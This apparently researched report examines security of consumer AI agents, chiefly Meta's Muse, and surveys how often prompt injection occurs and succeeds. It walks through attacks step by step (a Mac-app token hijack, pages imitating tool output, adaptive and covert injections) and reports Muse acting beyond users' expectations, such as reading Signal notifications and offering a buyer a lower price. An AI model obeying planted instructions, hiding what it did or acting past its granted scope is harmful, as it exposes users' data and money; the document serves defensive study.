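Muse is the easiest of these agents to examine. Meta pays outsiders to report Muse's flaws and has published some of them, and Meta employees' complaints have reached reporters. So even if Muse has a longer list of known flaws than Instinct, Dots or Grok Bot (an agent from Elon Musk's X, in beta since August), it isn't necessarily less safe. The reports on Muse describe serious flaws and some worrying mistakes, but none describes a criminal exploiting the flaws.

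### How Muse contains a hijacked agent

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta's engineers assumed someone would sometimes mislead the agent, so they tried to limit the damage. Each user's virtual machine has two separate areas. One contains the agent, the user's files and the tools the agent runs. The other contains passwords and login tokens, which are codes that prove to a service that a request comes from the user. It also contains Sentinel, a program that checks everything the agent tries to send to the internet.

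If Muse reads an email with a planted instruction to send the user's shop password to a stranger, the model may try to follow the instruction, but it doesn't have the password. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Sentinel adds the real credential only as a request leaves the machine. Payments work similarly, using a card number that is good for one purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

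This does less to protect the mail itself, because the agent has to be able to read it. To protect the mail, Sentinel must detect that an outgoing message is harmful or ask the user. Muse also shows users a record of everything it has done, which may help them discover a theft afterwards.

### One operator with access to everyone

A mistake at one company can affect many accounts. In the Instagram takeovers reported in June, attackers hijacked 20,225 accounts because Meta's AI support system sent password-reset links to email addresses without properly checking that they belonged to the account, according to Enterprise Security Tech. The system wasn't a consumer agent, but Muse's users rely on the same company to avoid similar mistakes. The figure is far more exact than any available for OpenClaw.

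Central operation also changes how harm is spread over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that intruders get into one in 1,000 self-hosted agents each month, and that a company-run service has a one-in-1,000 chance each month of a breach that exposes every user. The average user's risk would be the same in both cases, but the self-hosted agents would produce a steady stream of victims, while the company would probably go decades without any. Three months without a mass breach at Muse are therefore weak evidence that one is unlikely.

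Meta's own staff are part of the risk. At launch, company policy rather than encryption kept them from accessing users' data, according to *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*. Meta promised that a "Confidential VM", due later in 2026, would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. Zuckerberg said the company had recruited Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, to design it.

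### Gaps in the walls between users

The virtual machines are supposed to separate each agent from other users' agents and from Meta's internal systems. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, for the news site 404 Media, that Meta's engineers found several ways out of them shortly before the launch. At least one was related to a Linux weakness that researchers had found in July. According to internal documents and an unnamed Meta source, an ordinary Muse user could have exploited at least one of the flaws to reach sensitive company databases.

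Several security teams worked nights and weekends on fixes. They also reduced the number of internal systems that Muse's machines could connect to. Three Meta executives wrote in an internal post that the push began on August 27 and took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work probably continued after the launch on September 8. Koebler notes that a rush like this isn't necessarily unusual before a big launch.

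His source was more pessimistic, complaining of "half-baked protections" and saying that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. That is one person's account of what colleagues believe, and the prediction has no deadline. The flaws are better evidence, because the executives acknowledged "a sudden spike" in reported escapes.

An outside researcher broke into Muse about four months before its launch, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, which describes a disclosure Meta made on November 2. The researcher accessed conversations and tokens on machines that Meta employees were using to test the agent. A proxy, a program that forwards connections, added a label to each request, and Meta's software treated requests with that label as trusted. When Meta added another layer of proxies, requests from the internet got the same label.

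Some OpenClaw owners expose their control panels in much the same way, but Meta could correct its mistake with a single fix, before any customers had signed up. It paid the researcher $300,000 but hasn't disclosed how many machines were exposed or whether it cancelled the tokens.

### How a researcher took over Muse through its Mac app

Muse's Mac app, released on September 17, gives the agent a foothold outside Meta's cloud. With the user's permission it can get at files, messages, notes and the calendar. Four days later Patrick Wardle, a Mac security specialist who used to work for the US National Security Agency, published a way to take over a user's Muse through the app. It goes like this, according to Columbus and Xakep's *В ИИ-помощнике Meta Muse обнаружили серьезную уязвимость* (2026):

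1. The attacker gets a program or command to run on the victim's Mac. It needs no special permissions.
2. The program changes an undocumented setting in the Muse app, which determines where the app sends dictated speech to have it turned into text. The speech normally goes to Meta.
3. The victim dictates a request, and the app sends it to the attacker's server instead.
4. The attacker captures the token that identifies the user to Muse and uses it to read old chats and give the agent orders.

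Wardle's attack required hostile code on the Mac, unlike the similar token theft through OpenClaw's control panel, which required only a click on a link. Wardle pointed out that criminals often get such code onto a computer with ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to paste a command into their own machine and run it.

Meta called the flaw a local privilege escalation, meaning that a program already on the computer could gain extra powers, and said the practical risk was low. Meta has a point, because someone who can run code on a victim's Mac can already do a lot of damage. But the flaw was worse than Meta's label suggests. macOS normally makes a program ask before it uses the camera, and Wardle took pictures using Muse's existing permission. He also obtained the location of an iPhone linked to the same account and a list of commands for smart-home devices, which malware on a Mac couldn't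 ordinarily get.

Meta removed the setting within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix. Attackers had about five days between the app's release and the fix, and neither Columbus nor Xakep mentions a victim. Wardle's attack didn't defeat the protections in Meta's cloud. He argued that Meta could have avoided the problem by using Apple's speech recognition, which runs on the Mac itself.

The app has an automatic updater, so most users probably got the fix quickly. But the updater also had a flaw, which let an attacker with access to the Mac run code with Muse's privileges. Meta paid a researcher $1,000 for finding the flaw.

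### Attacks through web pages

An attacker may be able to reach Muse through a web page, without getting code onto the victim's computer. In September an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. The user would first have had to ask Muse to handle a link to a malicious page, then press "allow" on a prompt with a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*.

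Meta rated the flaw SEV-2, which Reuters described as the third-highest of five levels, then said that rating was a mistake and lowered it to SEV-3. It responded to the flaw by making the warning more prominent, which may help but still leaves the decision to users, who often approve such prompts by reflex.

Another researcher built a page that imitated the messages Muse receives from its own browsing tool. Muse then took actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell had found a similar weakness to imitated text. Meta says its filters now catch the original page and 100 variations, but eWEEK notes that the disclosure includes no independent check. Attackers could also try other variations.

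Meta paid $90,000 for that attack and another $90,000 for a way around the filters that hide one-time login codes in emails. Someone who can read those codes can often get into the victim's other accounts. Meta also paid $50,000 to the finder of an Android flaw that a malicious app on the same phone could potentially have used to steal Muse credentials.

Meta has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions. None of those 64 is a security incident by itself. The payments are also relevant to the sceptics' argument about criminal profits, because Meta offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects only one user, far more than a thief could take from most mailboxes. A person who finds such a flaw would often make more money by reporting it than by exploiting it, if they can deal openly with Meta and have no way to use the attack on thousands of people.

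### Permissions that reach further than users expect

Some of the most alarming reports don't involve this kind of flaw. One Meta employee's Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She hadn't connected Signal to Muse and didn't recall being asked about access to other apps, according to The Straits Times.

A colleague worked out what had probably happened. On his Android phone, Muse had permission by default to read notifications. Signal encrypts messages between phones, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt them to display them, so a program that can read notifications can read the text.

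Reuters tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. When they asked Muse to read Signal messages, it did so through notifications on Android and by combining screenshots with accessibility tools on an Apple laptop. The iPhone they tested blocked the same requests. The tests show what Muse can reach when someone asks, but not how often it reads private messages unprompted.

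Meta says Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That may be narrowly true, but someone who lets an app see notifications during set-up may not realize that this includes private conversations. In a similar dispute over Apple's Messages, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. Magazine, reported that Muse watched message notifications on his Mac without his permission. Meta's spokesperson replied that users have to turn on two settings first, and Aten said he had turned on neither, according to the Los Angeles Times.

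Matt Robb, by contrast, knew he had granted a permission but misjudged what it covered. His pickup address was on his Facebook Marketplace profile, and "always allow" let Muse use the profile without asking him each time. When a buyer arrived at his house, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying he was there. It also seems to have told a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum. Meta admitted that the lower price was an error, but giving a buyer the address is a normal step in a sale. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what Muse does in either case.

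Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo what has already happened. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps, and the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton cut Instinct off from her mailbox. But Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" what an agent has already read. Dots users can stop their agent from sharing its memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what ChatGPT has already received.

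### What Apple, Signal and others have done

Apple has made the most concrete change. On October 2 it announced new controls for the Mac, saying agents could access mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". It then released an update that sharply restricts how developers can use the accessibility tools and adds permissions designed for agents. According to Reuters, this effectively blocked the method Muse had used to read Signal on a Mac. Google said it was considering changes to Android, but added that people already have to grant access to notifications deliberately.

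Signal can't solve the problem alone, because the operating system decides which programs may read the screen or the notifications. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants app developers to have a consistent way to mark their apps as off-limits to agents. AI companies would have to respect the mark, and Apple and Google would have to enforce it. Without enforcement, the mark would give little protection against a hijacked agent, which could ignore it.

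Some websites block agents. According to Digital Trends, Amazon stopped Muse from shopping on its site, saying that the agent didn't identify itself as an AI and that Meta didn't have permission to use the site this way. The block was unrelated to Wardle's finding, but a hijacked Muse can't place orders on a site that blocks it.

### When a leak and an invention look the same

Some Meta employees received messages that seemed to belong to someone else. One got two bank balances, and others got messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. Many of these messages were worded as replies to questions the employees had never asked.

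Muse may have mixed up two accounts or invented the details, and users can't tell an invented balance of $2,722.58 from a real one. In some cases, the information is the user's own and Muse got it through a permission the user had forgotten, as probably happened with the Signal reminder. Users can check for this themselves, but they can't look in a stranger's account to see whether the other details are real.

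Meta could find out where the balances came from if it has kept the right records. It would first check whether they were in the text that its software gave the model just before the model wrote the message. If they were, Meta could trace them from there. If they weren't, it could check whether Muse had written the same message for another user and the software had delivered it to the wrong person. If neither check found a source, the model almost certainly made the balances up.

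Meta's spokesperson said that many of the apparent mix-ups were inventions and that the company had already dealt with them. That doesn't account for all of them, and Meta has an obvious interest in this explanation because a leak between accounts would damage it much more than a made-up number. In late September, a member of the Muse team said that a similar problem reported by a user was a temporary glitch that Meta had fixed the same day. The post about the bank balances came later, so either the fix was incomplete or this was a different problem.

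This makes a large difference to any count of incidents. If 500 users report seeing a stranger's data, the number of leaks could be anywhere from zero, if the model invented all of the data, to 500, if all of it was real. Anyone whose data did leak probably doesn't know. Researchers can't tell from complaints or a user survey which figure is closer to the truth.

The planned Confidential VM could make the answer harder to find. If Meta can't read the virtual machines' contents, its staff can't snoop, but they also can't search other users' data for a matching bank balance. A user could share their own records, which might show where the information entered the conversation but probably wouldn't show whose it was.

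Some employees reported losing money because Muse made up the prices of products they bought. If the reports are right, these were no-attacker incidents, even though nobody's data leaked.

The main cases compare as follows:

| Event | Type | Attacker? | Harm | Who confirmed it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff test machines open to outsiders (about May) | Demonstrated exploit | Researcher only | Researcher could see staff conversations and tokens | Meta | Shut down the service and corrected the check |
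| Ways out of Muse's virtual machines (August) | Flaw | None reported | None reported | Meta executives, in an internal post | Fixes and tighter limits on connections |
| Takeover through the Mac app (September) | Demonstrated exploit | Researcher only | None reported | Wardle and Meta | Removed the setting within a day |
| Malicious link that could open a virtual machine (September) | Flaw | Researcher only | None reported | Meta | More prominent warning |
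| Web page imitating Muse's browsing tool | Demonstrated exploit | Researcher only | None reported | Meta | New filters |
| Muse reading Signal messages | Unexpected use of a permission | No | Loss of privacy for users who hadn't knowingly agreed | Reuters' tests confirmed the access | Apple restricted the Mac route, and Google is considering changes |
| Messages with apparent strangers' data | Leak or invention | No | Unknown | Nobody has established which it was | Meta says it has addressed many cases |
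| Robb's address given to a buyer | Mishap under a broad permission | No | Stranger at his home at night | Robb | Robb disconnected most of his apps |
| Non-refundable Airbnb booking | No-attacker incident, if the report is right | No | Cost of the stay | One employee's post | None reported |
| Email that Instinct sent too early | Mishap | No | None evident | Press report only | Stanton disconnected her mailbox |

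## How often agents are attacked and how often the attacks succeed

The reports on Muse describe what researchers could do to it, and none describes a crime. The danger to users also depends on how often agents encounter hostile instructions and how often they follow them. Researchers have counted planted instructions on the public web and on GitHub, and AI companies and academics have measured how often test attacks work. These two kinds of evidence are hard to combine because the counts cover places where consumer agents do little of their work, and the test results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tried.

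### Planted instructions on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Because many pages only discuss the subject, they checked the matches and discarded 57% of them. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

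The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of these instructions, and most weren't traps for personal assistants. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but visitors don't see. The most common instruction, counting some extra cases from two other sources, is to return random numbers. Others are to write a story or repeat a phrase forever. The operators seem to want to disrupt programs that copy their content, or to make bots reveal themselves. A smaller group of instructions is meant to manipulate reputations, for example by declaring a page the only source on its topic that an AI should trust. An agent that obeyed might fail at its task or give its user a slanted answer, but it wouldn't take money from the user's bank account.

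The closest match to a hostile email is an instruction that a stranger leaves on somebody else's page, for example in a forum comment. Khodayari and colleagues found 220 such instructions on 127 pages, or about one page in 9.4 million. Another 2,124 were in material that outsiders write and a site publishes, such as job postings. Knowing who placed an instruction doesn't establish its purpose, since criminals also run websites.

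The total is also a poor measure of how many people are involved, because one operator can raise the count by thousands overnight by adding a line to a server's settings. All 12,075 injections came from 285 hosts, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases across the whole collection.

Few of the injections worked when the researchers tested them on 13 models. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

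Google found in its own scan of public pages that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and that most were unsophisticated. At that pace the number would roughly triple in a year, though three months is a short period to project from. The number of agents has also grown quickly, and neither Muse nor Dots existed in February. Each agent could encounter fewer hostile pages even if the total number of those pages keeps rising.

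### Hidden text on GitHub

Attackers have more to gain on GitHub, because the coding agents that read it often hold passwords and can run commands. Anyone with an account can file a bug report there, and a project's agent may well be the first to read it.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined 142.7 million public bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, mostly from June to September 2026. They had first tried searching one month of GitHub for phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection. So they searched instead for text that GitHub hides from people but passes on to agents. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, notes in a page's source that a browser doesn't display.

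They found 2,281 hidden passages addressed to an AI:

| Purpose | Passages |
|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | about 1,520 |
| Telling an AI reviewer what language, tone or format to use | 374 |
| Keeping agents away, or making them identify themselves | 345 |
| Attacks on somebody else's agent | 43 |

About one in 3.3 million items was an attack, but some of the attacks were carefully made. More than half were aimed at the agents that a project uses to sort reports, review code or run tests. About one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project first. In July somebody filed what looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini coding tool, with hidden instructions for the project's agent to copy an access token somewhere it could leak.

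Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no attack worked once they had stripped out the HTML comments. Stripping comments is easy, but it would also delete the notes that projects leave for their own agents.

Between June and September, the rate of AI-directed hidden text in new reports and code changes rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million. The fastest-growing use was projects' messages to their own agents, which grew fivefold, so the overall rise doesn't show that prompt injection doubled. The growth in these messages is still something of a security problem, because a stranger can forge them.

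### What the scans miss

Each scan's method misses some attacks. The web scan finds only the phrases on its list, and a competent attacker can avoid all of them. The GitHub scan finds only hidden text. The flaw behind the tampered Cline release could be triggered from a bug report's visible title, so this scan would have missed such an attack.

The web data also predate OpenClaw. Common Crawl collected the pages in October 2025, a month before Steinberger published it, so nobody can have written them with this kind of consumer agent in mind.

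A bigger problem is that the scans cover only public material. They exclude email, calendar invitations, private messages, shared documents and pages behind a login, and the web scan includes only the social media that Common Crawl can reach. Muse, Dots and Instinct do much of their work in those places. The counts also leave out malicious add-ons.

An agent that opened 1,000 pages a month, chosen at random from those that Khodayari and colleagues scanned, would meet a planted instruction of any kind about once in ten years. It would meet one that a stranger had left in a comment about once in nearly 800 years. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and they probably visit well-run sites more often than neglected ones. So ordinary browsing seems to have been a small source of danger, at least when the scan was made. There is no comparable figure for email.

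### How often models obey

Success is easier to study than attempts, because researchers can attack a model as often as they like. The most quoted recent figures come from a system card, the report that a company publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. It covers Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, and includes a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. These are the figures in the passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026):

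| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more on prompt injection than on any of its other agent safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with a browser agent running in Anthropic's own software.

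Anthropic chose which results to include in its system card, and they are flattering. They also measure models rather than products. For example, a test of Muse Spark leaves out Sentinel, which checks what Meta's agent sends. Newer models have come out since July.

The number of tries matters a great deal. If each try had the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be:

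1 − (1 − p)^k

In an earlier Gray Swan test, 4.7% of single attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, an older Claude model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. From that rate, the formula predicts that an attacker would succeed 38% of the time with ten tries and 99% of the time with 100. The actual success rates rose to 33.6% and 63%, less than predicted, so the tries weren't independent. Attacks seem to succeed quickly in some situations and almost always fail in others.

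The kind of work an agent does matters about as much. VentureBeat reports tests of Opus 4.6, a model from February, without extra safeguards. When the model operated a desktop through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% of the time with 200. In a coding task, none of the 200 tries succeeded. One number therefore can't sum up a model's resistance to attack, and a low attack success rate for a coding agent is poor evidence about an assistant that clicks through shopping sites.

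Readers also need to check the denominator of any attack success rate. Anthropic tested browser agents by giving an attacker 100 tries in each environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, compared with 8.0% for the model alone. Because 1.4% is a share of attacks, it doesn't show whether the attacker succeeded once or twice in nearly every environment or many times in a few and never in the rest.

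### Why fixed attacks understate the danger

Many tests send every model the same prepared message, but developers can train a model to refuse that message, and a real attacker can write a different one. A fair test therefore needs an attacker that learns from the model's responses and adjusts its messages.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, built one in October and let it loose on imitations of nine websites, including Facebook, Walmart and Slack. Each agent had an ordinary task to do while the attacker tried to make it do something else, such as send a message or change a setting. The attacker worked roughly like this:

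1. It began by covering the possible combinations of task and attack type, to see what happened.
2. It then picked an earlier attempt to improve on. Once it had enough successes to work from, it favored near misses, where the agent had done the harmful thing and later undone it.
3. A small language model rewrote the attempt, changing whatever seemed to have failed, such as the wording or the position on the page.
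4. A statistical model chose the most promising version, and the attacker tried it and recorded the result.

A program then checked whether the harmful change had happened on the site. With 100 tries per site, the learning attacker succeeded 20.4% of the time on average across eight models, compared with 15.2% for an attacker that picked its attempts at random. The gain varied by model. Success rose from 25.4% to 41.2% against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and from 8.0% to 15.2% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only from 6.9% to 9.7% against GPT-6.1 Sol.

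Those averages make current models look more exposed to strangers than they were. In one of the five attack types, the attacker adds text to the user's own request, which somebody who merely sends an email or writes a web page can't normally do. The results for the learning attacker look very different without it:

| Model | Added to the user's request | Ordinary page text | Pop-up | Fake notice | Advertisement |
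|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 38.9% | 42.3% | 39.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32.9% or 39.8% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The paper gives both figures for Sonnet 5.5 in the first column.)

Attacks through the page succeeded about a third of the time against GPT-4o and almost never against the two newest models. This is the best evidence here that developers have made progress against the attacks that strangers can carry out. But the attacker's rewriting model was small and was allowed to change only certain features of an attack, so a skilled person might do better.

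The attacks also made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks, which the success rate doesn't measure. The agents finished 61.9% of these tasks without an attack and 44.4% under attack. An agent that refuses to send money to a stranger but also fails to book the train has still failed its user, even if nobody would call that a security incident.

Beam, a model Reflection AI released in November, has undergone both kinds of test. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fixed attack in which a message in a tool's output is written as if it came from the user. The attack succeeded against Beam 3.1% of the time in one set of tasks and 3.6% in another. Across eleven models, success rates ranged from zero to 45%.

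Gray Swan then attacked Beam with Shade, an automated attacker trained on techniques from Gray Swan's public hacking contests. The injection test used 85 records of coding and personal agents at work, and ran either in Gray Swan's own software or in OpenClaw. Shade could make up to 200 attempts on each scenario. Reflection AI reports that individual attempts rarely worked but that a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios, though this summary also covers tests on hacking, propaganda and other harmful content. Shade had trained against Claude models, so its results are a poor guide to which company's model is safest.

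Beam resisted about 97% of fixed attacks, but an attacker that kept trying could still break it in most situations. Shaw, whose audit comes next, cites similar findings from earlier work, where attackers who adapted to eight different defenses got past them more than half the time.

A criminal who can't make 200 attempts on one victim can still open his own Muse account, attack it in private until a message works, and send only that message to everyone else. The risk to victims then depends on how often that message works on a new agent, and an average that includes his failed drafts is a poor guide to that rate. Pretesting is a good reason to take the persistent-attacker figures seriously even for crimes aimed at millions of people.

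Defenders can adapt too. Reflection AI added a short policy to the model's standing instructions, telling it to treat tool results as data. On the first set of tasks, this cut the fixed attack's success rate against the weakest model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1%. The policy probably wouldn't work as well against an attacker who had read it, and Reflection AI doesn't claim that it would.

### Tests that count the wrong thing

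Some published rates are wrong. In September, Shaw audited one prompt injection benchmark and found errors that nobody could have spotted from its results (*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, 2026).

The worst flaw was in the scoring. The benchmark counted an attack as successful if the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, but that list often included tools the agent needed for the user's task. For example, a user might ask an agent to check that some suppliers are in a company database, while a planted note contains instructions to look up their bank details and email them to an outsider. If the database tool was on the attacker's list, an agent that ignored the note and only checked for the suppliers was still counted as hijacked.

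Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs, this time checking what the agent had done with the tool. The success rate fell from 21.7% (56 attacks) to 1.2% (three attacks).

A separate error kept 39 of the 43 attacks from reaching the agent. The software planted an attack only if one field in the test file contained one of four exact phrases, and otherwise planted nothing and gave no warning. But the shared test environment contained a crude attack of its own, so the benchmark kept repeating that one while appearing to test dozens. The error therefore didn't necessarily make agents look safer, as one would expect if they had read no attack at all.

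The original benchmark reported a 62.8% success rate for attacks against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In the corrected version, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it.

The audit also found an error in the opposite direction. One model couldn't use tools at all, so it couldn't carry out attacks either. Readers could mistake its low attack success rate for good security.

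Shaw audited only one benchmark, so we don't know how many other published figures have the same faults. The corrected rates also come from fixed attacks, and he is clear that 0% doesn't mean the model is safe. The samples are small too. One of 43 attacks (2.3%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, but with so few attacks, the true rate for attacks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 12.1%. Any estimate of victims based on that rate would have the same thirtyfold range.

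Other tests are incomplete because most of them plant a command, whereas a fraudster may find it easier to lie. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that settles a dispute over damaged goods. The order record supports a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence falsely says that policy adds $175 for repairs. If the agent believes this, it pays $1,074.99 while still doing the task it was given.

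The researchers, most of them at Amazon, wrote attacks for 90 such cases and tried them on five models. In every case, the user's request named the record or rule that should have settled the matter. With no defense, the attacks worked 17.0% of the time. A defense that restricts which tools an agent may use, and how, lowered that only to 15.4%, because the agent was using the right tool with the wrong number. Another defense, which looks for planted text and deletes it, cut the success rate of attacks that openly stated the attacker's aim to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs still worked 12.1% of the time.

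The models tested were older, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may be harder to fool. People fall for this kind of lie too. But an agent selling a user's old keyboard will get many false claims from buyers, and a benchmark that consists of commands won't measure how well it handles them.

### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

A success rate also leaves out whether the victim finds out. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, split successful attacks into two groups. In an *overt* success, the agent's final reply mentions what it did on the attacker's behalf. In a *covert* one, the reply covers only what the user asked for. The two add up to the ordinary success rate:

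attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

Whether a successful attack is overt or covert depends largely on what the agent does last, because agents tend to report their most recent step. If an agent finishes by carrying out the planted order, its reply will often mention it. If it goes back to the user's task afterwards, the reply is about that task. Lee and colleagues found that the agent had gone back to its task in 68% of the covert successes they examined, and had stopped after the attack in 71% of the overt ones.

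An attacker can exploit this by writing the planted text so that the agent resumes its work when it has finished. The researchers built such an attack and ran it on 949 pairs of ordinary and hostile tasks, with no defenses in place:

| Model | All successes | Covert successes | Covert share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
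| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |

An older attack worked on the Llama model almost as often, 32.1% of the time, but only 2.6% of its attempts were covert. By the usual measure, the success rate, the two attacks are about equally dangerous, but most victims of the older one would have had a chance to notice it and call their bank.

These models are old, and far fewer of the attacks would succeed against a current one. But its output might be no more likely to reveal the attacks that did succeed. In Shaw's test, the only successful attack against GPT-5.6-terra, a newer model, was covert, though this is a single case.

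Lee and colleagues counted an attack as covert if the final reply didn't reveal it. They used another language model to classify each reply and checked a sample of its classifications against human judgments. They didn't observe real users, who might still discover a covert attack from a strange message in the sent folder or a payment on a statement. Users might also skim past a reply that does mention the attack.

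Because some attacks are covert, the small number of complaints is weaker evidence that agents are fairly safe. If 1,000 users a month lost something and one in 20 noticed and traced it to the agent, the public would hear of at most 50 cases a month. Hijackings are therefore more common than complaints suggest, even though the benchmark's loose scoring can make agents look much easier to hijack than they are.

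### From success rates to victims

These pieces fit into a simple formula:

expected victims per month = users × hostile encounters per user per month × success rate × chance of harm

A hostile encounter occurs when the agent reads a real attacker's instruction. The success rate is the share of encounters in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the chance of harm is the share of successful attacks in which somebody loses something. A planted instruction to buy a gift card does no harm if the user rejects the purchase or the bank refunds it.

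In an invented example, an agent has 10 million users, and each meets a hostile instruction an average of 0.001 times a month, or about once in 83 years. That makes 10,000 encounters a month. If 1% of these attacks succeed, the attackers briefly control 100 agents, and if 10% of those cases do harm, there are 10 victims a month. If each user instead met a hostile instruction 0.1 times a month, or once every ten months, and the other rates stayed the same, there would be 1,000 victims a month.

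The models resist attacks equally well in both cases. In the first, one user in a million would be affected each month, which would hardly ever make the news. In the second, it would be one in 10,000 each month, or about 12,000 people over a year.

Success rates can move the answer by as much. These cases keep the 10 million users and the 10% chance of harm:

| Hostile encounters per user per month | Success rate | Victims per month |
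|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 20% | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 20,000 |

The 0.2% is the rate at which single attempts succeeded against Opus 5. The 20% is an invented figure for a message that a criminal has first tested on his own account, and it would apply only until the provider blocked the message.

Hostile encounters are the least known of the four terms. Published user counts for Muse differ by only a factor of four. Success rates vary a hundredfold or more with the model and the attacker's effort, but anyone with access to a model can measure them, and the tests are improving. Nobody has measured the chance of harm for consumer agents, but it can't exceed 100%, so the 10% in the example is at most ten times too low, though it could be much too high.

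The number of encounters has no such ceiling. Assuming 1,000 random pages a month, the web scan implies about 0.0001 encounters per user per month if we count only strangers' comments, and about 0.008 if we count every planted instruction. Email could add almost nothing to that or far exceed it. Many people already get ordinary phishing emails more than once a month, and if a small share of those began to carry instructions for agents, the figure could pass 0.1 even if the public web stayed the same. The range from 0.0001 to 0.1 spans a factor of 1,000, and the upper end is a guess.

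The formula also treats its four terms as independent, but they affect one another. Criminals send more of whatever works, so a higher success rate would probably lead to more encounters. So would more users, because both would make attacks more profitable, a motive that forecasters and sceptics both rely on. If models resist nearly everything, attackers may hardly bother, and both the success rate and the number of encounters would fall. A modest improvement or decline in how well agents resist could therefore change the number of victims much more than the multiplication suggests.

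The victims would also be spread unevenly over time. An average of 10 a month might mean none for a year and then 120 in one afternoon, when an attacker sends out a message that works.

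## How to measure the incident rate over time

Nobody knows how often agents read hostile instructions, so we can't calculate the number of victims from attack success rates. Counting incidents directly would avoid that problem, but it requires three figures: the number of recorded incidents, how much people used their agents, and the share of incidents that went unrecorded. So far only the first exists, and it covers only public incidents.

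### Why the present counts are not rates

*The Agent Incident Registry*, whose data run to September 5, 2026, shows the difficulty well because its compilers were careful. They searched 17 kinds of source, including older databases, security advisories, academic papers and court records, and collected 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needed a link and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event, and the compilers excluded 52 leads without that support. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check wasn't an independent test of those labels.

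The amount of harm in the registry depends mostly on how each event became public:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

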